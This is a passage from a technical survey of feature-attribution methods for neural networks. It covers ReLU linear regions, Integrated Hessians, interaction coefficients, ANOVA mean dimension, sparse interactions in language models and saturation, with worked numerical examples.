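The approximation can still be good. Replacing each square in the identity for $ab$ with ten straight pieces takes 18 ReLU units and a linear term. On the unit square, the result is within 0.0025 of $ab$, so the attributions from probing are within 0.005 of the Shapley values. But the approximation's slopes can be wrong by up to 0.1, because each piece has a constant slope while the true slope changes.

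Along a single feature, a ReLU network's second difference is

$$D_i(x,h)=\sum_k s_k\,\max(0,\,h-|d_k|),$$

where $s_k$ is the slope change at kink $k$ and $d_k$ its distance from $x$. With many small kinks of the same sign, this sum falls about fourfold when $h$ is halved, as for a smooth curve. The individual kinks become visible only when $h$ is comparable to their spacing. Kinks of opposite sign can cancel over a large step and reappear at smaller ones, which is another reason to use several step sizes.

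### Integrated Hessians and the need for a smooth activation

Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2021), in *Explaining Explanations*, extend integrated gradients to pairs of features by applying the method to its own attributions. Their method, Integrated Hessians, gives a pair of different features the value

$$\Gamma_{ij}=(x_i-x'_i)(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\!\!\int_0^1\alpha\beta\,\frac{\partial^2f\bigl(x'+\alpha\beta(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i\partial x_j}\,d\alpha\,d\beta.$$

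The values for all ordered pairs, including each feature paired with itself, should add up to the total change in output. They generally do not on a ReLU network, because the computed second derivative is always zero. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, the computed interaction between $a$ and $b$ is zero, and the values add up to about 0.31 instead of 1.

Janizek and colleagues therefore replace ReLU, without retraining, with the smooth function

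$$\mathrm{SoftPlus}_\beta(z)=\frac1\beta\log(1+e^{\beta z}).$$

This $\beta$ sets the sharpness of SoftPlus and is unrelated to the integration variable above. SoftPlus spreads each kink over a width of about $1/\beta$, so the integral can include the change in slope. In the example, $\Gamma_{ab}$ approaches 0.17 as $\beta$ grows, and the values again add up to 1.

For one hidden unit, the largest difference between SoftPlus and ReLU is $0.69/\beta$, or 0.069 at $\beta=10$. A larger $\beta$ brings SoftPlus closer to ReLU but concentrates the curvature in a narrower band. For a one-layer network, Janizek and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of integration points that grows with $\beta^2$. They report that fewer than 300 points were enough in their problems, and often about 50. The explanation describes the smoothed network, so users should also compare that network with the original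 on the coalitions.

If a region contains a kink, a bound based on the largest curvature grows without limit as the smoothed network approaches the original ReLU network, because the curvature of a SoftPlus unit at its bend is proportional to $\beta$. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest extending their bound on attributions to ReLU networks by smoothing them less and less, but this does not work for such regions.

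Integrated Hessians values are on a different scale from Shapley interactions, even for a multilinear function. For $ab$ between $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, Integrated Hessians gives ¼ to each of the four ordered pairs, including each feature paired with itself, whereas the Shapley interaction is 1. If only a few pairs matter, comparing outputs with each feature present and absent avoids both the smoothing and the change of scale.

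### How large linear regions are

For a ReLU network, one can calculate the distance from an input to the nearest boundary. If $z_k(x)$ is the input to hidden unit $k$, including its bias, the distance is

$$\min_k\frac{|z_k(x)|}{\|\nabla z_k(x)\|}.$$

Each fraction is the distance to the plane where one unit would switch. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola prove in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019) that no unit switches within the smallest of these distances. They calculate all the gradients for an input with $D$ features by sending $D+1$ inputs through a copy of the network with its on-off pattern frozen.

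Their description of a region as a set of linear inequalities also makes it possible to check a whole box without visiting its corners. For a unit that is on at the query point, the lowest value its frozen formula takes in the box is

$$z_k(x)+\sum_i\min\left(0,\;\frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}(x'_i-x_i)\right).$$

A ReLU network is affine across the box between the baseline and the query point if the lowest pre-activation over the box is at least zero for every unit that is on at the query point, and the highest is at most zero for every unit that is off. For $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ with query point $(1,1)$, the lowest pre-activation is −1 with a baseline of $(0,0)$, so the check fails. With a baseline of $(0.6,0.7)$, it is 0.3, so the check succeeds.

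The regions are usually far too small for this check to succeed with a distant baseline. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, trained fully connected ReLU networks to between 95 and 98 per cent test accuracy on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with 784 pixels per image. They measured the distance from 10,000 random points to the nearest boundary and averaged over 12 runs. Throughout training, the average distance stayed between about 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of hidden units. For a network with three layers of 64 units, that is between 0.002 and 0.008. Distances from training and test images were similar. Individual distances varied over many orders of magnitude, so the average is a poor guide to the distance for a particular input.

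Hanin and Rolnick also counted the regions along lines through the origin and a training image, using 100 lines in each of six runs. The count stayed close to the number of hidden units, dipping early in training and then recovering. This is far below the theoretical maximum, which grows exponentially with depth. But integrated gradients with an all-zero baseline would follow part of such a line, so its path can still cross many boundaries.

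Lee and colleagues measured the radius within which a four-layer MNIST network is guaranteed to be affine. They compared ordinary training with training that adds a penalty to push the boundaries between affine regions away from the data.

| Training | Accuracy | Median radius | Largest radius | Regions containing the 10,000 test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.0006 | 0.0091 | 10,000 |
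| With penalty | 98% | 0.0092 | 0.107 | 9,986 |
| With penalty, lower accuracy allowed | 97% | 0.0297 | 0.4345 | 8,523 |

With ordinary training, every test image lay in a region of its own. The penalty increased the median radius about fifteenfold at the same accuracy, and about fiftyfold when accuracy fell by one percentage point. The gain was much smaller for an 18-layer image network trained on the photograph dataset Caltech-256. Calculating the exact radius for this network would have taken too much computation, so Lee and colleagues measured how much the gradient changed between nearby inputs. The penalty reduced the median change by only about 6 per cent.

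More recent work looks at the density of the boundaries. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, add a little random noise to the biases and define local complexity as the expected amount of boundary per unit volume near the data. They show that it is approximately

$$\sum_k\mathbb E\bigl[\|\nabla z_k(x)\|\;\rho_k(x)\;\mathbf 1_k(x)\bigr],$$

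where $\rho_k(x)$ is the probability density of the noisy bias at the value that would make unit $k$ switch at $x$, and $\mathbf 1_k(x)$ is 1 if the unit can affect the output there and 0 otherwise. The density is high where many units are close to switching and respond steeply to the input.

Patel and Montúfar discuss earlier experiments, and replicate similar ones, in which the number of regions near the data drops sharply late in training. Hanin and Rolnick saw no such drop, but their training curves cover only 20 epochs (passes through the data). The drop doesn't necessarily make attribution more reliable because, according to Patel and Montúfar, networks that undergo it tend to become nearly piecewise constant. Such a network is flat around each query point, so most of its change has to happen between those points, in space that a box to a distant baseline will cross.

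None of these measurements includes the size of the bends. A network with thousands of boundaries can be nearly straight if the slope barely changes at each one, and a single boundary can produce a large interaction. If the linear region is small, one affine formula can't give exact attributions, but the second difference is still needed to measure how much the bends affect the output.

### Measurements of local linearity

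Research on adversarial examples, which are small changes to an input that alter a model's prediction, has produced other measures of how straight a network is. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) defines the departure from linearity as the largest gap between the training loss and its gradient prediction in a small neighbourhood:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon,x)=\max_{\delta\in B(\varepsilon)}\bigl|\ell(x+\delta)-\ell(x)-\delta^\top\nabla\ell(x)\bigr|.$$

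It searches for this maximum with 50 steps of gradient-based optimisation. The departure fell when training used stronger adversarial attacks, so the paper added it to the training objective as a penalty. *Efficiently Training Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (2022) instead penalises the norm of the Hessian divided by the norm of the gradient. Dividing by the gradient norm distinguishes a steep straight function from a bent one.

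*Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports the departure from linearity under random perturbations for 10,000 ImageNet validation images. The average was $3.55\times10^{-3}$ for an ordinarily trained model and $8.2\times10^{-6}$ for one trained on adversarial examples. Their accuracies on unaltered images were 84.2 and 77.2 per cent, respectively. Training can therefore make a network much closer to linear around its inputs, with some loss of accuracy.

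The results vary widely between images. For the ordinarily trained model, the standard deviation was nearly eight times the mean, and the geometric mean was about $2.7\times10^{-5}$, less than a hundredth of the arithmetic mean. A minority of images therefore accounts for most of the average, so even when a model's average is good, the query point itself still needs to be tested.

Like the curvature bound of Taimeskhanov and Garreau, these measures include mixed derivatives, which can be nonzero even in a multilinear function. A low value is good evidence for multilinearity within the small neighbourhood tested, but a high value could come from interactions alone.

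### Language models and exact linear formulas at one input

Recent work on language models often relies on local linearity in the model's internal states instead of its inputs. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026), for example, the log-odds of a behaviour are a function $g$ of an internal state $v$. If the norm of the Hessian of $g$ is at most $L$ throughout a neighbourhood, the error of a linear approximation around the state $v_*$ is at most

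$$\frac L2\,\|v-v_*\|^2.$$

*Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (2026) proves a similar result for changes at selected internal sites, with the size of each change weighted by a matrix. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026) derives error bounds for estimates of how much single tokens matter, and describes the smoothness it needs as a working assumption. All three results assume smoothness, and a numerical guarantee requires a value for the curvature bound $L$. Second differences along the directions in which the internal state moves would give a lower bound on $L$ for a particular model, but the true value could be larger.

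James Golden's *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) takes a different approach, using a linear formula to reproduce the outputs of two sizes each of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. The method treats certain nonlinear parts of the calculation as constants when differentiating. The resulting matrix, the detached Jacobian, reproduced the output vector with an error of about one millionth of the vector's standard deviation. The ordinary Jacobian, the matrix of true first derivatives, did not reproduce it.

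Golden presents this as evidence of local linearity, but the comparison is at a single input. A linear formula can match the output exactly there and still have the wrong slope, so that it predicts even small changes poorly. The activation function Swish, $x\sigma(x)$ with $\sigma$ the sigmoid, is an example. At $x=2$ the sigmoid is 0.881, and treating it as a constant gives the linear formula $0.881x$, which reproduces the output of 1.762 exactly. At $x=1.9$ this formula is wrong by 0.021, while the tangent taken at $x=2$ is wrong by only 0.0003.

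Exactness at one point does not determine the attributions either. For $ab$ at $(1,1)$, freezing $b$ gives $1\cdot a$, which credits the whole output to $a$, while freezing $a$ gives $1\cdot b$, which credits it all to $b$. Both formulas reproduce the output exactly, but the Shapley values with a baseline of zero are ½ each. In a gated network, the attributions therefore depend on which parts the method freezes.

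Golden, Sandler and York (2025), in *Equivalent linear mappings of deep networks are a promising path for biology*, acknowledge this limit when they describe language models as "point-wise" linear, unlike piecewise linear ReLU networks. For ReLU networks without biases, the ordinary Jacobian is enough. Scaling the input of such a network by a positive number scales the output by the same number, so the whole line from a zero baseline to the query point usually lies in one linear region. Integrated gradients then equals the gradient times the input. The Shapley values can still differ from this product, because the other corners of the box may lie in other regions, as they do for $\mathrm{ReLU}(2a-b)$.

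In simulated genetic data, Golden and colleagues took pairs of gene locations and averaged the Jacobian over all combinations of their variants. They report that this recovered the true pairwise interactions with high fidelity. Comparing Jacobians between inputs can reveal how one gene changes the effect of another, which a single Jacobian cannot.

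## Measuring how many features act jointly

A network that passes the second-difference test can still have joint effects among any number of features. A general surrogate can recover these effects from a few hundred outputs only if most of the effects are negligible. Coalition outputs alone are enough to measure whether most are negligible, so bending inside the box does not affect the result.

### Interaction coefficients

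For a set of features $S$, the interaction coefficient $m_S$ is the part of the output for $S$ that its smaller subsets do not account for. The formula, known as inclusion and exclusion, adds and subtracts the outputs of every coalition within $S$:

$$m_S=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T).$$

Suppose the function $2a+3b+4ab$ from earlier gains a third feature $c$, and the masked game has these outputs:

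| Coalition | Output | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| a | 2 | 2 |
| b | 3 | 3 |
| c | 1 | 1 |
| a, b | 9 | 9 − 2 − 3 + 0 = 4 |
| a, c | 3 | 3 − 2 − 1 + 0 = 0 |
| b, c | 4 | 4 − 3 − 1 + 0 = 0 |
| a, b, c | 16 | 16 − 9 − 3 − 4 + 2 + 3 + 1 − 0 = 6 |

These are the coefficients of the multilinear extension, $2z_a+3z_b+z_c+4z_az_b+6z_az_bz_c$. Sharing each one equally among its members gives Shapley values of 6, 7 and 3.

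Computing a coefficient of order $k$ requires $2^k$ outputs, and computing all coefficients up to pairs for ten features requires 56. One more output, for the full coalition, can reveal higher-order coefficients. In the example, the coefficients up to pairs add up to 10 but the full coalition outputs 16, so the remaining 6 must come from higher orders. If the two values matched, higher-order coefficients could still be present, because they can cancel each other out.

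High-order coefficients are also sensitive to noise. If each output has an independent error with standard deviation $\sigma$, the error in a coefficient of order $k$ has standard deviation $2^{k/2}\sigma$, which is $2\sigma$ for a pair of features and $32\sigma$ for ten.

### The share of variance at each order

Functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) summarises a model by how much of the variation in its output comes from single features, from pairs, and so on. It requires a probability distribution under which the features are independent. The effect of a set $u$ is the average output given the features in $u$, minus the effects of all smaller subsets:

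$$f_u(x)=\mathbb E\Bigl[f(x)-\sum_{v\subsetneq u}f_v(x)\;\Big|\;x_u\Bigr].$$

Effects of different sets are uncorrelated, so their variances $\sigma_u^2$ add up to the total variance $\sigma^2$.

In the example, let each feature be present with probability ½. The average output is 4.75, and it rises to 7.5 when $a$ is present, so the effect of $a$ alone is 2.75 when present and −2.75 when absent. The same calculation for every set gives this breakdown:

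| Order | Variance | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.69 | 81% |
| 2 | 4.19 | 17% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 2% |

The three-way coefficient is the largest in the game, but order three accounts for only 2 per cent of the variance. All three features are present together in only one of the eight coalitions, and the lower-order effects account for most of the jump in value there. The best surrogate with no interactions above pairs therefore has an $R^2$ of 0.98, but its Shapley values are 5.5, 6.5 and 2.5 instead of 6, 7 and 3. The value for $c$ is too low by a sixth.

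The mean dimension, a measure that the statistician Art Owen introduced, condenses the breakdown into one number by averaging the order, weighted by share of variance:

$$\nu=\sum_u|u|\,\frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sigma^2}.$$

The mean dimension is 1 for an additive function and 1.22 in the example. It depends strongly on the distribution of the features, so a reported value means little unless the distribution is also given. Hoyt and Owen (2020) give a formula for products in *Efficient estimation of the ANOVA mean dimension*. Their formula gives a mean dimension of 5.0 for $x_1x_2\cdots x_{10}$ if each feature is 1 with probability ½ and 0 otherwise. The mean dimension is only 1.5 if that probability is 0.9, and it is 10 if each feature is 1 or −1 with equal probability.

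### Estimating order without every coalition

The mean dimension combines $2^n-1$ variances, but $n$ averages are enough to compute it. For each feature, redraw its value while keeping the others fixed, and take half the average squared change in output. This quantity, the total index, is the combined variance of all effects that involve the feature. An effect of order $k$ counts in the total index of each of its $k$ features, so

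$$\nu=\frac1{\sigma^2}\sum_{j=1}^n\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\bigl[(f(x)-f(x\text{ with feature }j\text{ redrawn}))^2\bigr].$$

In the example, the total indices are 11.75, 14.75 and 3.25. They add up to 29.75, and dividing by the variance of 24.44 gives 1.22 again.

Hoyt and Owen compare three ways of drawing $N$ pairs of inputs for each of $n$ features. Drawing every pair afresh takes $2Nn$ outputs. Pairing each of $N$ starting inputs with $n$ others, each with one feature changed, takes $N(n+1)$. "Winding stairs", which changes one feature after another in a continuing sequence, takes $Nn+1$. Reusing outputs can be less efficient even though it requires fewer of them, because a single extreme output then enters several squared differences. For some products of features, fresh pairs are more efficient. Winding stairs was the best choice on the digit classifier they tested.

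When the mean dimension $\nu$ is low, high-order effects can account for only a small share of the variance. Effects of order $k$ and above account for at most $(\nu-1)/(k-1)$ of it, so a mean dimension of 1.2 leaves at most 10 per cent for orders three and above. A high mean dimension is harder to interpret. A value near 8 could mean that typical effects involve eight features, or that 99 per cent of the variance is additive and 1 per cent comes from a joint effect of about 700 features.

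One can measure the share of variance at each order directly by fitting surrogates of increasing order to randomly drawn coalitions and comparing their $R^2$ on held-out coalitions. With enough data, the $R^2$ of the best surrogate of order $k$ is the share of variance up to that order. This is practical for ten features, but a pairwise surrogate for 500 features has 125,251 coefficients, so fitting it requires a way to find the few that matter.

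### Mean dimension of image classifiers

Hoyt and Owen estimated the mean dimension of a small convolutional network that classified MNIST digits with 98.5 per cent accuracy. They used 13 distributions for the 784 pixels, including pure noise and values resampled from images of a single digit. For the ten scores that the final softmax converts into probabilities, the mean dimension was between 1.35 and 1.92. By the bound above, interactions among three or more pixels account for at most 18 per cent of the variance when the mean dimension is 1.35, and at most 46 per cent when it is 1.92. Interactions among 100 or more pixels account for less than 1 per cent in every case.

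The estimates for the probabilities ranged from about 3 to 36, except for two impossible values above 784 that came from dividing by an output variance close to zero. Hoyt and Owen attribute the higher estimates for probabilities to the exponentials in the softmax, which turn sums into products. The choice of output scale can determine whether a network looks low-order, as it can with log-odds and probabilities for a tabular classifier.

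The low values also depend on sampling each pixel independently. The resulting inputs don't look much like digits, and the network may behave differently on real digits. In *The Mean Dimension of Neural Networks*, Hahn, Feinauer and Borgonovo (2022) tried to reduce this problem for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. They transformed the pixels into principal components, which are uncorrelated weighted sums of pixels, and varied one component at a time. The table combines their results with those for the digit classifier.

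| Network and task | Output | Mean dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | scores before softmax | 1.35 to 1.92 |
| LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 | negative log-probability of the true class | 2.97 |
| DenseNet-121, CIFAR-10 | same | 5.55 |
| ResNet-101, CIFAR-10 | same | 7.91 |

The ResNet-101 result is therefore a reason to doubt that pairs of features are enough for image classifiers in general. The mean dimension of ResNets rose from 6.1 with 18 layers to 7.7 with 50, then stayed near 8 up to 152 layers. The comparison with MNIST is confounded, though, because Hahn and colleagues changed the data, the output and the features together. Principal components mix pixels, so an interaction between two components need not be an interaction between two pixels. Components can also depend on one another even when they are uncorrelated.

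Tabular models can have substantial interactions too. Hahn and colleagues trained a network to reproduce Level E, a simulator that uses 12 uncertain quantities to predict radiation doses from buried nuclear waste. The network's mean dimension was about 2.1, consistent with earlier findings that the simulator has strong interactions. Even a model with few features may not be low-order when the process that generated the data multiplies their effects.

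They also measured mean dimension layer by layer and found that it rose mainly at the activation functions. In an untrained network with 200 random inputs, mean dimension averaged 1.86 with ReLU and 1.05 with tanh, a smooth activation.

The coefficients also depend on the size of the region. For a smooth function, a coefficient of order $k$ shrinks roughly as the $k$th power of the distance from the baseline, so halving the distance roughly halves single-feature effects, but divides pair effects by four and triple effects by eight. In *Can I Trust You More?*, Tsang, Sun and colleagues (2018) similarly warn that interaction orders can become too large to be informative if a sampled neighbourhood covers too much of the model's behaviour.

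### Sparse interactions in language models

For text, the features are usually words or sentences, and a special mask token replaces each absent one. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) searches for important joint effects among up to about 1,000 such features. It uses Fourier coefficients, which are the ANOVA effects of a masked game when each feature is present with probability ½. Each coefficient is an average over all coalitions, which reduces noise. With ten features and an independent error of $\sigma$ per output, every Fourier coefficient has an error of $\sigma/32$, compared with $32\sigma$ for the ten-way interaction coefficient.

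SPEX chooses the masks so that each of a few hundred sums combines many Fourier coefficients. If few coefficients are large, many sums contain only one large coefficient. Shifting the masks changes the sign of that coefficient in a pattern that identifies its set of features, and an error-correcting code recovers the set from noisy outputs. The method then subtracts the coefficients it has found and repeats the search. Kang and colleagues set the code to handle about five features per set, because the important sets usually had fewer than five.

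The surrogates predicted outputs on randomly masked inputs up to 20 per cent better than purely additive methods did. The gain came from interactions between words, as in "never fails", where two words that each look negative are positive together.

SPEX needs tens of thousands of model outputs for one input. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce this about tenfold by fitting boosted decision trees to randomly masked inputs and reading the Fourier coefficients off the trees. They tested four tasks:

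| Task | Model | Features per input |
|---|---|---|
| Film review sentiment | DistilBERT | 256 to 512 words |
| Questions over several articles (HotpotQA) | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 64 to 128 sentences |
| Arithmetic and counting over a paragraph (DROP) | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 256 to 512 words |
| Matching images and captions (MS-COCO) | CLIP-ViT-B/32 | 60 to 85 image patches and words |

Averaged across the tasks, the surrogates were about 15 to 25 per cent more faithful than an additive fit. For sentiment and captions, about 200 Fourier coefficients fit as well as the full set extracted from the trees. These results are good evidence that a small number of joint effects can explain most of the variation under random masking. Higher-order effects could still exist, because the SPEX code limits the order it can recover and a tree can combine only as many features as it has levels. Any such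 effects would appear in the variation that the surrogate misses.

With 500 words, about 95 per cent of random masks hide between 228 and 272 words, so a high $R^2$ shows that the surrogate fits the model on text with about half the words missing. Shapley values, however, give as much total weight to coalitions with one word missing as to coalitions with 250 missing. Butler and colleagues provide some evidence nearer the full text. They used each surrogate to choose the features whose removal would change the output most, and removing these features changed the output more than removing those chosen with the additive fit.

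They also found that the important sets form a hierarchy. In 20 examples from the sentiment and caption tasks, more than 80 per cent of the sets obtained by dropping one feature from an important set were also important. This hierarchy partly follows from the choice of coefficients. The ten-way product has a single nonzero interaction coefficient, but all 1,024 of its Fourier coefficients are nonzero and equal in size, so the product would look perfectly hierarchical. The number of important effects in a model can therefore depend heavily on which coefficients are used.

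Butler and colleagues mention that SHAP attributions, used as an additive surrogate, can have an $R^2$ below zero on such tasks, which is worse than predicting a constant. The Shapley values can still be correct, because they divide up the total change and do not minimise prediction error. In the three-feature example, an additive surrogate with the correct Shapley values has an $R^2$ of 0.37, while the best additive fit reaches 0.81.

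### When interactions must be sparse

*Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2024) proves that a classifier has few large interaction coefficients if it meets three conditions. The output is the log-odds of the true class, and $\bar u(m)$ is how much higher the output is on average when $m$ of the $n$ features are present than when all are masked.

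| Condition | Requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No very high orders | every coefficient above some order $M$ is zero, which follows if all derivatives above order $M$ vanish | largely assumed, with coefficients close to zero at high orders in the sentences shown |
| Confidence rises as masking falls | $\bar u(m)$ never decreases as $m$ grows | holds for 84.5 to 89.9 per cent of sentences |
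| Confidence does not collapse | $\bar u(m')\ge(m'/m)^p\,\bar u(m)$ for $m'\le m$ | average $p$ between 1.11 and 1.18 |

The evidence comes from three language models (OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B) tested on 1,000 sentences, with ten words from each sentence used as features. When $p=1.18$, the average rise with half the words masked is at least 44 per cent of the full rise.

The proof starts from the chance that a random coalition of $m$ features contains a given set of $k$. If $A_k$ is the sum of all coefficients of order $k$, then

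$$\bar u(m)=\sum_{k=1}^{M}\frac{\binom mk}{\binom nk}A_k.$$

The third condition limits how fast $\bar u(m)$ can grow, since it requires $\bar u(m)\le m^p\,\bar u(1)$. Slow growth at every coalition size limits each $A_k$ to roughly the order of $n^{p+\delta}$, where $\delta$ is a correction that depends on the network. If the coefficients of order $k$ mostly have the same sign, a limited sum leaves room for only a limited number of large ones. The number whose size is at least $\tau$ is then at most of the order of

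$$\frac{n^{p+\delta}}{\tau\,|\eta_k|},\qquad \eta_k=\frac{\sum_{|S|=k}m_S}{\sum_{|S|=k}|m_S|}.$$

In the experiments, the language models had an average of 29 to 51 large coefficients out of a possible 1,024, compared with bounds of 184 to 293. A five-layer network on tabular data had 54, with a bound of 229. A coefficient counted as large if it was at least 5 per cent of the largest coefficient for the language models, or at least 10 per cent for the tabular network.

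These results are stronger evidence for sparsity than for low order. Ren and colleagues set $M=9$ in experiments with ten features, so their first condition excluded only the ten-way coefficient. The second condition failed for 10 to 15 per cent of sentences. Those sentences had about 1.5 to 2.2 times as many large coefficients as the rest, but still far fewer than the 1,024 possible.

Certifying a new input with the bound requires every coalition output, because the share $\eta_k$ depends on the coefficients. When positive and negative coefficients nearly cancel, $\eta_k$ is small and the bound becomes weak. The theorem also bounds only the number of large coefficients, not the total effect of small ones. Nearly a thousand coefficients, each just under 5 per cent of the largest, could together outweigh it many times over. Anyone who drops the small coefficients should therefore check the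 remaining error on coalitions.

Ren and colleagues list cases where sparsity fails, including periodic outputs, random noise, and tasks that depend on whether a sequence has an odd or even number of ones, since changing any single input then reverses the answer. A more common case is an "or" relationship, where saturation produces the interactions. If any one of ten blue patches is enough for a network to recognise the sky, the interaction coefficients include 1,023 nonzero terms with alternating signs.

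One remedy is to allow "or" terms alongside the ordinary "and" terms, but the explanation is then no longer unique. For example, "$a$ or $b$" can be written as one "or" term or as three "and" terms, $a+b-ab$. In *Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2024), from the same research group, explained a fixed BERT model's output on one sentence twice. They changed only the starting values of the search for the sparsest split between "and" and "or" terms, yet the two sets of top interactions overlapped by only 21 per cent. They also note that small input noise can change which high-order interactions the method extracts. To get more consistent results, they look for interactions shared by several networks trained on the same task.

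The inclusion-exclusion coefficients do not have this ambiguity, because the masked game determines them uniquely. The ambiguity matters to someone who reads a short list of interactions as a description of how the network computes its output. It does not affect Shapley values, as long as the terms reproduce every coalition output.

### How order changes during training

The number of features that act jointly also depends on how long a network has trained. In *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured the strength of interactions at each order during training in networks for images, text and three-dimensional shapes. For images, they chose ten patches as the features.

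Before training, most of the strength was at middle orders. Independent noise on ten-feature coalitions would also produce a peak, at about order six, so this need not reflect any structure in the network. In the first phase of training, the middle and high orders weakened and low orders became dominant. In the second, the networks gradually learned interactions of higher and higher order. This phase began about when the gap between training and test loss started to widen, which Ren and colleagues interpret as the start of overfitting. They also derive the two phases mathematically.

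Hahn and colleagues' findings fit the second phase. Mean dimension on CIFAR-10 rose between epochs 10 and 120 and then levelled off, although their measurements would not have shown an initial fall before epoch 10. On Level E, mean dimension stabilised after about 40 epochs, when the losses also stopped improving.

*The twin peaks of learning neural networks* (2024) varies the size of the model instead of the training time. It uses the Boolean mean dimension, a version of mean dimension for functions with two-valued inputs. This measure and the test error both peaked at the size where the network could just fit its training data, then fell for larger models. Networks that were more robust to adversarial attacks had a lower Boolean mean dimension.

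High order is still not a reliable sign of overfitting across architectures. All three main networks that Hahn and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 fitted the training data perfectly. ResNet-101 had the highest mean dimension but the lowest test error (19 per cent), while LeNet-5 had the lowest mean dimension and the highest test error (30 per cent). Some high-order effects are presumably useful for recognising photographs. A measurement of order applies to one set of weights, so anyone using it to judge attributions has reason to repeat it after further training or fine-tuning.

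### What low order means between the corners

For masked words, low order on coalitions may be all that matters, because a word is either present or masked. Integrated gradients on word embeddings (the vectors that represent words inside the model) still uses intermediate values, and low order on masked inputs doesn't establish how the network behaves there.

The Ishigami function, a standard test case that Hahn and colleagues use, is an extreme example:

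$$f(x)=\sin x_1+7\sin^2x_2+0.1\,x_3^4\sin x_1.$$

With each feature uniform between $-\pi$ and $\pi$, the function's mean dimension is only 1.24, and a trained ReLU network reproduced this value almost exactly. If every feature is $-\pi$ at the baseline and $\pi$ at the query point, all eight coalition outputs are zero, so every interaction coefficient and Shapley value is zero too. Inside the box between these two points, however, the output reaches 17.7, and integrated gradients attributes −9.7 to $x_1$ and 9.7 to $x_3$.

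In this example, a low mean dimension over the whole range did not rule out strong bending either, because functional ANOVA counts the effect of a single feature as order one, however curved it is.

Cross derivatives measure interactions inside the box. Lerman, Venuto and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Local, Global, and Higher-Order Interactions in Deep Learning*, use them for pairs and larger groups, and report that they detect interactions better than a method based on the network's weights. The coefficient of a pair is the integral of its cross derivative over the rectangle that the two features span, with the other features at baseline. For $a^2b$, with $a$ and $b$ between 0 and 1, the cross derivative is $2a$, which ranges from 0 to 2 but integrates to the correct coefficient of 1. The cross derivative at one point can therefore be far from the coefficient, especially in a ReLU network.

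For tabular data, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *ORACLE*, divide each feature's range into bins and fit a table of effects for every feature and every pair of features to the network's outputs. With ten features and five bins each, this takes 761 coefficients, compared with 56 for a pairwise masked game. They report that the method recovers known interactions more accurately than SHAP-based sampling methods in synthetic and tabular tests, but is less suitable for the internal representations of images and text. The tables can separate interaction order from bending along individual features if they are fitted inside the box with evenly spaced bins. A poor fit suggests interactions among three or more features or variation within bins. If the fit is good, second differences close to zero along every row and column mean that the network is close to multilinear at the scale of the bins.

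## Detecting saturation and sharp changes of behaviour

A network can be flat around the query point even though changing the features from their baseline values to their query values changes the output a great deal. Take $f=\min(a+b,1)$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and query point $(1,3)$. The output equals $a+b$ until the sum reaches 1, then stays at 1. At the query point the sum is 4, and the output is 1 at every input within a distance of 2.1.

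Every local check passes there. The gradient and the second differences with small steps are zero, and a linear surrogate fits nearby samples exactly with both feature coefficients at zero. Someone who read those zeros as attributions would conclude that neither feature matters, although together they raised the output from 0 to 1.

| Method | $a$ | $b$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the query point times distance | 0 | 0 | 0 |
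| Removing one feature from the query point | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adding one feature to the baseline | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Shapley values | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| Integrated gradients | ¼ | ¾ | 1 |
| Diagonal probing with exact integration | ⅙ | ½ | ⅔ |

Integrated gradients reaches the cap a quarter of the way along its path. Until then both slopes are 1 and $b$ moves three times as far as $a$, so $b$ gets three times the credit. The Shapley values do not depend on how far $b$ moves, because either feature alone is enough to reach the cap. Removing one feature at a time involves no approximation but gives the same misleading zeros as the gradient.

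Second differences across the whole box can find the bend, but only when the other feature, $b$, is strictly between 0 and 1. As $a$ moves from 0 to 1, the output is a straight line when $b=0$ and flat when $b=3$.

### How a cap creates interactions of every order

Now suppose that $n$ features are each large enough to reach the cap alone. Every coalition outputs 1 except the empty one, which outputs 0. If the empty coalition also output 1, the terms in the inclusion-exclusion formula would cancel for every non-empty set $S$. Its zero leaves

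$$m_S=(-1)^{|S|+1},$$

so each coefficient is $+1$ for an odd number of features and $-1$ for an even number. This is the "or" relationship again, and here it comes from nothing more than a cap on a plain sum. The Shapley values are $1/n$ each. A surrogate that keeps the correct coefficients for single features and pairs but drops the rest gives each of ten features $1-\tfrac92=-3.5$ instead of 0.1.

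A tensor network can represent this game easily, because a constant minus a single nonzero entry has rank at most 2 across any split. Sampling is harder, because only one of the 1,024 coalitions of ten features differs from the others, and a random sample of 100 coalitions has about a 10 per cent chance of including it. If the sample misses that coalition, the surrogate outputs 1 everywhere and gives every feature an attribution of zero. Kernel SHAP avoids this error by constraining the attributions to sum to the total change, which requires the output of the empty coalition.

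A test for pairwise interactions can also miss a cap. If the cap is 1 and three features each contribute ½, any two together reach it exactly, so every pairwise coefficient is zero, but the coefficient of the triple is −½.

### Where networks saturate

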